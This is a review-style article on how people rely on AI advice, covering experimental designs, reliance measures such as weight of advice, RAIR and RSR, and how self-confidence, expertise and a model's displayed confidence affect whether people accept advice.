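# Human Reliance on AI Advice: Self-Confidence, Task Risk, Task Complexity and the Effect of Attacks on the Final Decision

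## What reliance means and how experiments measure it

Human reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people's decisions follow the outputs of AI models. Psychologists and computer scientists study it mostly in controlled experiments. Many of these resemble a situation in which a physician judges that a scan shows a tumour, then sees an AI model's diagnosis of "no tumour" and must choose between the two. The model's diagnosis is advice, which means any output a person may use in a decision, whether an answer, a recommendation or a prediction. The diagnosis affects the patient only through what the physician does next, even if it is wrong or an attacker has corrupted it.

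Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a physician who would have found a cancer alone but misses it after seeing incorrect advice, so following advice more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right.

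Nobody can meet that standard when a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot, because the physician has no way to tell a good diagnosis from a bad one. The best policy is then to always follow a model that is more accurate than the physician on average, and never follow one that is less accurate. But if the errors are systematic, a physician who notices, for example, that the model fails on blurred scans can overrule it there and follow it elsewhere, and the two together may do better than either would alone.

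Researchers asked these questions about automation before AI advice. Schemmer and colleagues trace the idea to work by Lee and See, who treated misuse and disuse of automated systems as two forms of inappropriate reliance. Some of that older research judged reliance by the overall result. By that standard, an operator who is right 50% of the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. Research on AI advice has moved towards judging each decision separately.

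### Trust and reliance

Reliance is behaviour that an observer can see directly, while trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues adopt Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust and reliance often go together, but a bank's client may distrust the adviser and still follow a recommendation because it is the best option available, or trust the adviser and decide that this particular recommendation is a mistake. Other attitudes, such as self-confidence, also affect reliance.

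In three investment experiments, participants' stated preferences for human or AI advice did not match how they used it. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran the experiments with more than 1,250 people and published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*; Antipov (2026) describes them in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or from an AI, and most chose the human. They then worked through investment tasks with real money at stake. In each task they chose a provisional amount, received a recommendation from a human or AI adviser assigned at random, and could revise the amount. In all three experiments, the AI's recommendations changed people's choices about as much as the human ones did. Musso and Kappes also measured trust in one experiment. People who trusted AI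 less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

Although most participants preferred a human adviser, the preference was mild on average. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments with 138 and 578 participants, which are probably the first two of the three. On a scale from 0 (a strong preference for an AI adviser) to 100 (a strong preference for a human), with 50 marking indifference, the average in the smaller experiment was 56.78. A mild preference for humans hardly affected how much participants used the advice. Those who strongly preferred humans used human advice somewhat more, and those who strongly preferred AI used AI advice more. Because the experiments assigned advisers at random, they cannot show how often people who dislike AI would choose not to consult it outside the laboratory.

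Other evidence goes against the finding of equal influence. Roberts ran an investment experiment with 384 people for a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics and found that they gave more weight to advice labelled as human, but only when the adviser recommended investing less than they had first intended. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier studies, that separates people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect". The equal influence that Musso and Kappes found may therefore be specific to their task or to the advice they gave.

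People can also rate AI advice more favourably than human advice without acting differently. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants make a donation decision after a discussion with an AI chatbot or another person, or with no advice at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ between the groups, including the group without advice. Advice may still raise some donations and lower others, leaving the average unchanged. To detect such changes, a researcher needs to know what each person would have donated before receiving advice.

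### Answering before the advice, or with it

In a sequential design, the participant answers first, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The design comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system and the "judge" is the person who makes the decision. Musso and Kappes used this sequential design. Because the researcher has both answers, they can see any change after the advice for each decision.

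When the answers are numbers, the usual measure of that change is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose an investor first puts in £40, the adviser recommends £60, and the investor ends at £50. The investor has moved £10 of the £20 towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Musso found an average of 0.43 per round in the smaller of her two experiments, so the average move was a little less than half of the way to the advice.

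The formula has no value when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is then zero. It is unstable when the two are close. For example, an investor who starts at £59, hears £60 and ends at £62 has a weight of advice of 3. Researchers have to decide whether to drop or cap such cases, and their choice affects the average. Different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average. If 43 people in every 100 adopted the advice outright and the other 57 ignored it, the result would be the same 0.43 as if everybody had moved 43% of the way.

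A sequential design also changes the situation it measures. It makes people form their own answer before they see the advice, when some would otherwise defer to the model without forming one. People who have committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it. The switching rate in a sequential experiment may therefore be a poor measure of how much people rely on advice that is on the screen from the start.

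In a concurrent design, the participant sees the task and the advice together and answers once. Many working systems operate this way because it saves time. By comparing people who had advice with people who had none, researchers can learn whether the advice raised or lowered accuracy on average, but not which decisions it changed.

A person can agree with a model without relying on its advice. If a task has two possible answers, and the person and the model are each right 80% of the time with independent errors, both will be right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%. They will therefore agree on 68% of cases even if the person never looks at the advice.

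### One hundred scans

An invented example shows how far the common measures can differ on the same data. In a sequential experiment, a physician judges 100 scans as "tumour" or "no tumour" before and after seeing a model's verdict on each. The physician's initial verdicts are right on 70 scans, and the model's are right on 80.

| Physician's first answer | Model's advice | Scans | Physician's final answer |
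|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right on all 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong on all 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the right answer on 12, keeps the wrong one on 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the right answer on 7, switches to the wrong one on 3 |

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for data of this kind. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switched to the right answer when they were first wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people kept the right answer when they were first right and the model was wrong. Both leave out the 70 scans on which the physician and the model agreed from the start, because nobody can tell from those whether the physician relied on the model or on their own judgement.

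| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers, out of all scans | 79 of 100 |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice, out of all scans | 85 of 100 |
| Switching | Changes to the model's answer, out of all initial disagreements | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| Weight of advice | Average over the disagreements, with "no tumour" as 0 and "tumour" as 1 | 0.5 |
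| RAIR | Switches to the right answer, out of cases first wrong with right advice | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Underreliance | Wrong answers kept, out of the same cases | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| RSR | Right answers kept, out of cases first right with wrong advice | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| Overreliance | Switches to the wrong answer, out of the same cases | 3 of 10, or 30% |

With yes-or-no answers, the weight of advice is 1 for every switch and 0 for every refusal, so its average equals the switching rate. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was correct. RAIR and RSR do, but they need to be interpreted together. A physician who always switched to the model's answer would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never switched would have the reverse.

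The 85% agreement rate doesn't show how much the advice helped the physician in the example, or how much more it could have helped. The physician improved from 70 right answers to 79, but would have got 80 by copying the model every time and 90 by following its advice exactly when it was right.

Many researchers instead measure how often the final answer matched the advice when the advice was right, and how often it differed when the advice was wrong, ignoring the first answer. By that count, the physician followed right advice on 72 of 80 scans, or 90%, and resisted wrong advice on only 7 of 20, or 35%. The physician therefore seems to accept good advice readily and hardly resist bad advice. Judged by RAIR and RSR, which are 60% and 70%, the same physician appears slightly better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice. The gap comes from the scans on which the physician and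 the model initially agreed. On ten of them, both made the same mistake independently, and the count that ignores the first answer treats all ten as failures to resist the model.

Schemmer and colleagues object to the looser count partly on ethical grounds. A physician who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the model's advice is in a different position from one who would have got it wrong anyway. A practical weakness of their own measures is that they use few of the decisions. The RSR in the example is based on ten scans, so one more lapse would lower it from 70% to 60%. Such cases become scarcer as the model gets more accurate. Experimenters can get more of them by choosing scans on which the model errs, but participants then see a model that errs more often than it would in use.

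### Inferring reliance when there is no first answer

If the same physician had seen the advice alongside each scan, the researcher would have 100 final answers, 85 of which match the model's. The researcher could not tell from those answers that 70 of the 85 would have matched without the advice. A group of cognitive scientists has addressed this problem by estimating the missing first answers statistically.

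Their participants alternated between blocks of images with AI assistance and blocks without it. From the unassisted blocks the researchers estimated θ, the probability that a given person would classify a given image correctly alone. They used a standard equation from the theory of testing:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

Here a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the image, and s is how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. The estimates let the researchers predict how a person would probably have answered an image they saw only with advice.

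They then assumed a simple rule for using the advice. A person whose own answer matches the model's keeps it, and a person whose answer differs switches to the model's with probability α. When the advice is right, a person can give the right answer in two ways: by having it already, or by lacking it and switching. The probability of a right answer is therefore

θ + (1 − θ) × α

The researcher observes how often people answer correctly with advice and has an estimate of θ, so α is the only unknown. In the physician example, on the 80 scans where the model was right, the physician was right 75% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Solving 0.75 + 0.25 × α = 0.90 gives an α of 0.6, which is the RAIR from the sequential version. On the 20 scans where the model was wrong, the physician gave the model's wrong answer 50% of the time alone and 65% with advice. The same calculation gives an α of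 0.3, which is the overreliance rate.

The full model estimates α separately for 36 combinations of three levels of the person's confidence, four levels of the AI's confidence and three image classifiers of differing accuracy. To check the model, the researchers had 60 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with the advice on screen, and 75 others do the same task in a sequential design. The pattern of reliance inferred for the concurrent group qualitatively resembled the switching observed directly in the sequential group, but α is still an estimate that depends on the model's assumptions.

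Some of those assumptions are open to doubt. The equation for θ describes people working alone, but people may try less hard when an answer is in front of them. Someone who copies the model without looking at the image looks the same in the data as someone who formed an answer and gave it up. The researchers also assumed that a person who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong categories, but real errors cluster, as when people mistake a blurred dog for a cat. If the classifier makes the same mistake, some answers that people reached on their own will be counted as reliance.

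### Where studies measure differently

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments that measure appropriate reliance through behaviour. They kept 22 studies out of 729 search results, excluding experiments that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, because these measures do not distinguish appropriate reliance from reliance in general. They found no settled concept of appropriate reliance among the 22 studies and sorted them into three views, two of which account for ten studies each. Twenty studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one, with some using both.

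The choice of measure can make studies appear to differ even when the people in them were equally easy to mislead. In the example, the looser count put overreliance at 65% of the 20 scans with wrong advice. Suppose a second physician is initially right on all 20 scans and, like the first, switches to the model's wrong answer on 30% of the scans they initially got right. The looser count would put the second physician's overreliance at only 30%, while RSR would be 70% for both.

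Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from differences in how studies measure reliance. Schemmer and colleagues compared five earlier studies of whether explanations of a model's advice help people rely on it appropriately. Two measured accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, two measured how often people followed each kind, and one measured only how often people followed wrong advice. The effects ranged from positive to none to negative. The studies also tested different kinds of explanation, which may have contributed, and the published results alone are not enough to separate the two possible causes.

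The participants and the advice also vary between studies. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, so physicians like the one in the standard example are rare in the data. Seven used simulated AI advice instead of a working model's output. The investment experiments are even harder to compare with these studies, because Musso and Kappes did not test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable. Their participants moved towards the advice, but whether that was overreliance depends on how good the advice was.

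## How a person's self-confidence affects whether they take advice

Someone who only wants to be right should follow a model's advice when the model is more likely than they are to be right on the case at hand. Self-confidence is a person's estimate of their own chance of being right, so people who misjudge that chance may wrongly follow or overrule the model. Experiments have repeatedly found that people take less advice when they are more confident, but it is much less certain that correcting their self-confidence makes them rely on advice more appropriately.

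### The comparison rule

Let p be the chance that a person's own answer is right on a given case, q the chance that the model's is right, and b the chance that both are right. Then:

chance that only the person is right = p − b

chance that only the model is right = q − b

When the person and the model disagree, the model is more likely to be right if q is greater than p. This holds even if they tend to make the same mistakes, because b cancels out.

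A hypothetical example with two physicians illustrates the effect of misjudging one's own accuracy. Each judges 100 scans with help from a model that is right on 80 of them, and both know the model's accuracy. Without the model, the first physician would be right on 60 scans but believes their chance of being right is 90% on every scan. The second would be right on 90 but believes their chance is 60%.

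| | Overconfident physician | Underconfident physician |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 75 |
| Only the physician right | 10 | 15 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 5 |
| What the physician does | Keeps every answer | Follows all the advice |
| Right final answers | 60 | 80 |
| Right final answers if self-confidence were accurate | 80 | 90 |

The overconfident physician rejects correct advice on 30 scans, which is underreliance. The underconfident physician abandons a correct answer for wrong advice on 15 scans, which is overreliance. Accurate self-confidence would not prevent every such error, because the first physician would then follow the model on every scan and get wrong the 10 on which only the physician was right. A person can therefore follow wrong advice without having misjudged anything.

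An error in self-confidence changes the decision only if it makes the person wrong about whether they or the model is more likely to be right. The first physician could overestimate their own chance of being right at 75% and would still follow the model. Misjudging the model can cause the same mistake. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, point out that a person who adopts a wrong suggestion may have trusted the model too much or themselves too little, and that the two problems need different remedies.

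The rule also shows who is exposed to an attack. If an attacker makes the model wrong on one scan, q falls to zero for that scan, but a physician who doesn't notice will still believe q is 80%. That physician will accept the wrong answer if their own confidence on the scan is below 80%.

To get the most out of the rule, a person must be well calibrated and also able to tell which of their answers are more likely to be right. A physician who is right on 70 of 100 scans and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but would follow an 80% accurate model every time and get 80 right. If the physician could instead identify 50 scans on which they are right 90% of the time and 50 on which they are right half the time, they could keep their own answers on the first 50 and follow the model on the others. They would then get 45 + 40 = 85 right, provided the model is equally accurate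 on both sets.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The idea that self-confidence affects reliance predates AI advice. Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) was a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, supervised by Neville Moray, and the two published a paper under the same title in 1994. Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could run parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee and Moray compared these choices with the operators' ratings of their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Operators generally used the automatic controllers when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when the reverse was true.

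Trust minus self-confidence resembles q − p, but ratings are not probabilities. An operator who rates both their trust and their self-confidence 7 out of 10 does not necessarily think that they and the controller would do equally well. The operators were also choosing whether they or the controller would run a process over time, while a person who receives advice can decide separately in each case.

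Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied this question for AI advice in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*. They varied whether people had good or bad experiences with an AI model and modeled quantitatively how confidence changed. They concluded that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, although both should matter by Lee and Moray's account.

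The experiment used chess, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, which also describes a later study by the same group on design tasks. In that study, both kinds of confidence affected whether designers accepted the AI's input, but in opposite directions, as the subtraction predicts. The conclusion that only self-confidence matters therefore did not hold for the design tasks.

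Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures. When the AI performed badly, their self-confidence fell and they became more likely to accept its next suggestion. Under the comparison rule, this cycle can arise if a bad result lowers a person's confidence in themselves more than their confidence in the model, because the model then looks better by comparison.

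### Confident and unconfident decisions

In an experiment reported in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted whether companies' shares would rise or fall over three days. They read 20 short summaries of calls between company managers and analysts. For each summary, they set a slider between −100 (fall) and 100 (rise), and the distance from zero counted as their self-confidence. They then saw an AI prediction and could move the slider again. When their first prediction differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's prediction 23.2% of the time if their self-confidence was above the median and 42.3% of the time otherwise.

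Takayanagi and colleagues also told participants that the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate, choosing the figure at random for each task. Participants accepted 26.9% of the conflicting predictions when told 51% and 36.3% when told 80%. The random assignment makes this good evidence that beliefs about the model also affect reliance, contrary to a strict reading of the chess study. The effect came mainly from confident decisions, where acceptance rose from 16.0% to 29.8%. On unconfident decisions, it rose only from 39.8% to 44.9%, which was not statistically significant.

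Shares could only rise or fall, so when a participant disagreed with a prediction, exactly one of the two was right. The acceptance rates can therefore be converted directly into RAIR (how often participants corrected a wrong first answer) and RSR (how often they kept a right one).

| Self-confidence | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 79.1% |
| Low | 41.2% | 56.8% |

Participants with low self-confidence accepted more advice, both right and wrong, than more confident participants did. They accepted wrong predictions slightly more often (43.2%) than right ones (41.2%). We would expect this if self-confidence affects only how often people follow a model's advice, not which advice they follow.

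Takayanagi and colleagues say that shaping people's self-confidence could improve performance by nearly 50%, but they did not test this. They compared how often confident and unconfident participants accepted advice, and assumed that changing a person's confidence would make them behave like the other group. The 47.6% and 51.6% they report are relative changes in how often people accepted right and wrong advice, not in accuracy. Achieving both changes would mean lowering people's confidence when the advice was right and raising it when the advice was wrong, which requires knowing the answer. Under the same assumption, lowering confidence in every case would make people accept right advice 13 percentage points more often and wrong advice 22 points more often.

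In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adoption of the AI's answer also fell as confidence rose, from 81.8% at the lowest of five confidence levels to 35.9% at the highest.

People with low self-confidence can still be selective about the advice they take. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) asked 132 people to sort photographs. Each person got advice from one of three image classifiers, which were less accurate than people working alone, about as accurate, or more accurate. Advice from all three improved people's accuracy, even advice from the least accurate. When participants reported low confidence, they were still far more accurate than they would have been by copying the classifier every time.

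In the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, participants came close to the best possible result, which the researchers estimated by counting an image as correct if either the person or the classifier got it right. The researchers suggest that people are practised at recognising everyday objects and know when they cannot make one out. Participants also saw the right answer after every image, so they could learn how good they and the classifier were. People have no such familiarity with predicting share prices from a paragraph. The difference between the two experiments suggests that low self-confidence is less harmful when it accurately reflects where a person needs help.

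### People who overrate their performance

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people who perform poorly at a task to overestimate how well they did. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested whether such people rely too little on AI. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments, first alone and then after seeing a model's advice. The questions came in two batches of six, and the model was right on four in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right. The researchers subtracted the actual number from the estimate to sort participants into three groups.

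| Estimate of own score in the first batch | Switched when they disagreed with the model | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 27% | 45% |

The 101 people who overestimated their score switched less often than the others and rejected much more correct advice. He et al. conclude that overrating oneself leads to underreliance, as the comparison rule predicts. But the rule also predicts that people who keep their own answers will do well when the model is wrong, and this group had the lowest average RSR. The RSR figures are uncertain because each batch had only two questions with wrong advice, so each person's RSR came from at most two decisions. Still, the group did badly both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, which suggests that these participants had trouble with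 the questions as well as being overconfident.

A more serious problem is that the researchers identified overconfident people by comparing their estimated score with their final score, which depends partly on whether they took the advice. Suppose two participants each get three of the six questions right at first and estimate a final score of four. One accepts correct advice on two more questions and scores five, so they have underestimated their score. The other rejects the same advice and scores three, so they have overestimated theirs. Rejecting good advice can therefore put a person in the overconfident group, and some link between overconfidence and underreliance would appear even if self-confidence had no effect on reliance.

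Between the batches, participants answered four more questions. A random half of them received a tutorial that showed the right answer to each question and, if they had chosen a wrong one, explained why it was wrong. The model gave wrong advice on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also showed these participants the model's mistakes.

The tutorial group included 87 people who had misjudged their first score, by an average of 1.67 questions. After the tutorial, their average error was 1.14 questions. Their reliance changed as follows.

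| Estimate in the first batch | Measure | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high (50 people) | RAIR | 24% | 36% |
| | RSR | 29% | 52% |
| | Accuracy | 46% | 51% |
| Too low (37 people) | RAIR | 68% | 45% |
| | RSR | 72% | 30% |
| | Accuracy | 73% | 55% |

People who had overestimated their score improved, but not by enough to meet He and colleagues' strict statistical threshold. People who had underestimated it got significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made them feel superior to the model, or made them distrust it by showing its errors. Yet they switched to the model's answer about as often after the tutorial (48%) as before (47%), which is hard to reconcile with a new reluctance to follow it.

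Chance could explain much of both changes. With only six questions, some people were classed as underestimators because luck raised their scores above what they expected, and they would tend to score lower on the next batch. Some people in the other group were unlucky and would tend to improve. After the tutorial, the two groups' accuracy was 55% and 51%, close to the average of 57% for the whole study. Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who didn't avoids this problem. When He and colleagues did this for everyone's second batch, they found no significant effect of the tutorial on accuracy or on any measure of reliance.

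### Trying to correct self-confidence

Most of this evidence is correlational. Lee and Moray related reliance to ratings, and Takayanagi and colleagues grouped decisions by people's reported confidence. Takayanagi and colleagues also randomly varied the tone of the summaries, and participants were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one, but the researchers did not use that variation when comparing acceptance rates. Chong and colleagues changed people's experience with the AI, which can affect much besides self-confidence. He and colleagues assigned the tutorial at random but only measured how people assessed themselves. A hard question can lower a person's confidence and also make them less willing to think it through, so a correlation between confidence and reliance may overstate the effect of confidence itself.

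Ma, Shi and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their participants saw a person's profile, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also reported their confidence, from 50% to 100%. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped answers with similar confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. For example, if someone reports 90% confidence on half of their answers and gets 70% of those right, and reports 60% on the other half and gets 60% right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

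In their first study, 94 people received advice with no attempt to change their confidence. Those with a larger calibration error showed more underreliance (a rank correlation of 0.40) and more overreliance (0.34). Both measures counted wrong final answers and ignored first answers. People who were bad at the task would tend to score higher on all three, so the correlations do not separate poor self-knowledge from poor skill.

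The second study tested three ways of improving calibration on 241 people who worked without AI:

- One group had to say which details of the profile pointed the other way, and why their answer might be wrong.
- Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with the coins later converted to money.
- A third first made 20 practice predictions, with the right answer after each one and charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

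The first and third methods reduced calibration error compared with an untreated group, but betting did not. All three made people more accurate. People in the untreated group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two better-calibrated groups did, so they seemed unaware that their confidence was poorly calibrated.

The third study combined the practice session with AI advice. In it, 57 people practiced with feedback, 60 received no calibration, and everyone saw the model's suggestion along with its confidence. The practice reduced calibration error. It also made people who disagreed with the model more likely to choose whichever answer had the higher confidence. Their first answers were right 78% of the time on average and their final answers were slightly better, both above the model's 75%. The group without calibration did not beat the model at either stage.

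Ma, Shi and colleagues report that calibration reduced underreliance but not overreliance. The drop in underreliance may not mean that people used advice differently. The measure ignores people's first answers, so it falls when they get better at the task, even if they treat advice exactly as before. The 20 practice questions with answers probably did make them better. The two groups switched to the model's answer about equally often. They were also about equally accurate on the questions where they had first disagreed with the model, and this result best isolates how people chose between the two answers.

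Calibration also made some errors more common. The model was right on nine of the ten questions where it had high confidence and on six of the ten where it had low confidence. Its confidence was therefore misleading on seven questions, the one it got wrong with high confidence and the six it got right with low confidence. People who had practised made fewer errors than the others on the remaining 13 questions but more on these seven. Siding with the more confident party is reasonable when nothing else distinguishes the two answers, but it makes a person easier to mislead when the model is confident and wrong, and better self-knowledge does not prevent this.

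AI can affect people's self-confidence, although the approach also assumes that it doesn't. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), randomly assigned advice raised people's self-confidence.

### Expertise and spotting errors

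An expert might rely on a model less because they are confident in their own judgment or because they can see errors in the model's output. In the comparison rule, a confident expert has a high estimate of p, while an expert who can spot errors has a better estimate of q for the case at hand. Confidence alone would lead an expert to reject good advice along with bad, whereas the ability to spot errors would let them reject only the bad advice.

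Self-confidence may also prompt people to look for errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who were more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating and steering the output of generative AI. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. These results are self-reported, however, and confident people may simply rate their own checking more favorably.

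Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent, a model that can carry out many steps of a task by itself. The group included five people from each of four jobs: data scientist, designer, product manager and software engineer. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they thought aloud as they worked.

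The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Without intervention, the agent created a label for "leaving" from some of the data and then used the same data to predict it. The resulting model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but it was only recovering the rule the agent had used to create the label. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had one with this flaw. None of the 11 noticed, although four of them counted as experts. Only two of the 20 participants recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were expert data scientists.

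This suggests that knowing the subject helped people find the error but did not guarantee that they would. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding what they had built, against 22% for novices, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them, a data scientist with more than ten years' experience, handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said. People who kept more control of the work understood it better but completed less of it.

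The study cannot cleanly separate expertise from self-confidence, because its expertise score combined participants' years of experience and frequency of practice with their self-rated confidence. A more confident person with the same skills would have scored as more expert. Participants with higher scores also tended to trust AI more, and seven of the eight experts were in the high-trust group. If self-confidence had been the main reason for the experts' caution, their trust in the agent should have made them less cautious. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which is appropriate for a study of 20 people and one task.

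Distrust did not help people find the agent's errors when they lacked the knowledge to work without it. The designer who reported the least trust in AI still had the agent do most of the work, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She read the output carefully but said she could not identify problems in it. Her choice was reasonable by the comparison rule, since even a doubtful answer from the agent was probably better than one she could produce alone.

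Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. The analysis was meant to measure the effects of a piece of software but excluded employees who did not use it. This mistake was visible in the text, and 70% of participants caught it. The analysis also reported correlations close to zero, then discussed what a negative correlation would mean without saying that there was essentially no relationship. None of the 20 participants caught this second mistake, which required comparing the text with the numbers.

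## How the model's confidence and advice affect a person's own confidence

Self-confidence affects whether people take a model's advice, and the advice also affects their self-confidence. A physician who feels surer of a diagnosis because a model agreed with it may skip a second look at the scan. Many models also show a confidence level beside each answer, as a percentage or a word such as "high". People use this level to judge the advice, but it can also change how confident they are in their own judgment.

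### When people follow the displayed confidence

Displayed confidence is most useful when it is higher on a model's right answers than on its wrong ones, a property researchers call metacognitive sensitivity. Like a person, a model can be perfectly calibrated without this property if it displays the same confidence on every answer. Conversely, a model that displays 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a person who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) confirmed that people make better decisions when the model has greater metacognitive sensitivity. But people don't always notice when it is missing. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that high displayed confidence can increase trust even when the advice is inaccurate.

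Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw an AI suggestion with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions and made half of them right. On the eight puzzles where the confidence label matched the suggestion's correctness (high when right, low when wrong), the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On the seven where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five suggestions had medium confidence.

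When participants' first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, they switched more often than not if the suggestion's confidence was labelled "high", but mostly kept their answer if it was labelled "low". When their first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they usually kept their answer even if the label was "high", though they switched more often than when it was "low". They rated high-confidence suggestions as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was misleading made much less difference to these ratings (2.09 against 2.21).

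Fregosi and colleagues call the first eight puzzles well calibrated and the other seven miscalibrated, but calibration describes many answers together. A perfectly calibrated model is still wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and they would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people follow a good or bad confidence label on a single case, and does not compare a calibrated model with a miscalibrated one. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. No group worked without the labels, so we can't tell whether showing confidence helped overall.

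*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which correcting a model's calibration hardly changed what people did. In one, 150 people saw a neural network's estimate of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acting as loan officers said how likely they were to approve a loan, then could revise their answer after seeing the network's estimate of the chance of repayment. Different groups saw different versions of the estimates, and decisions followed the calibrated versions about as closely as the originals.

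The researchers also adjusted the estimates using prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A standard formula for this is:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is how large it seems, and γ sets the amount of distortion. With the value that Nizri and colleagues used, 0.71, a stated 90% seems like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. They applied an approximate inverse of the formula, so they showed a calibrated 80% as more than 90%. In both experiments, participants' decisions followed these adjusted estimates more closely than the calibrated ones, but their stated trust in the model did not change.

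Calibration had little to correct, since the original estimates were off by about 9 percentage points on average for rain and 6 for loans. The calibration method also kept the estimates in the same order, so it could not make the network much better at separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The prospect theory adjustment made the estimates more extreme, which may have made the differences between cases easier to see. However, Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people followed the estimates, not whether they made better decisions.

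Experienced people may pay little attention to displayed confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI agents. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted why teams revised their answers. Teams cited agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in only 2.2%. When they relied on the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time, although this figure comes from few decisions.

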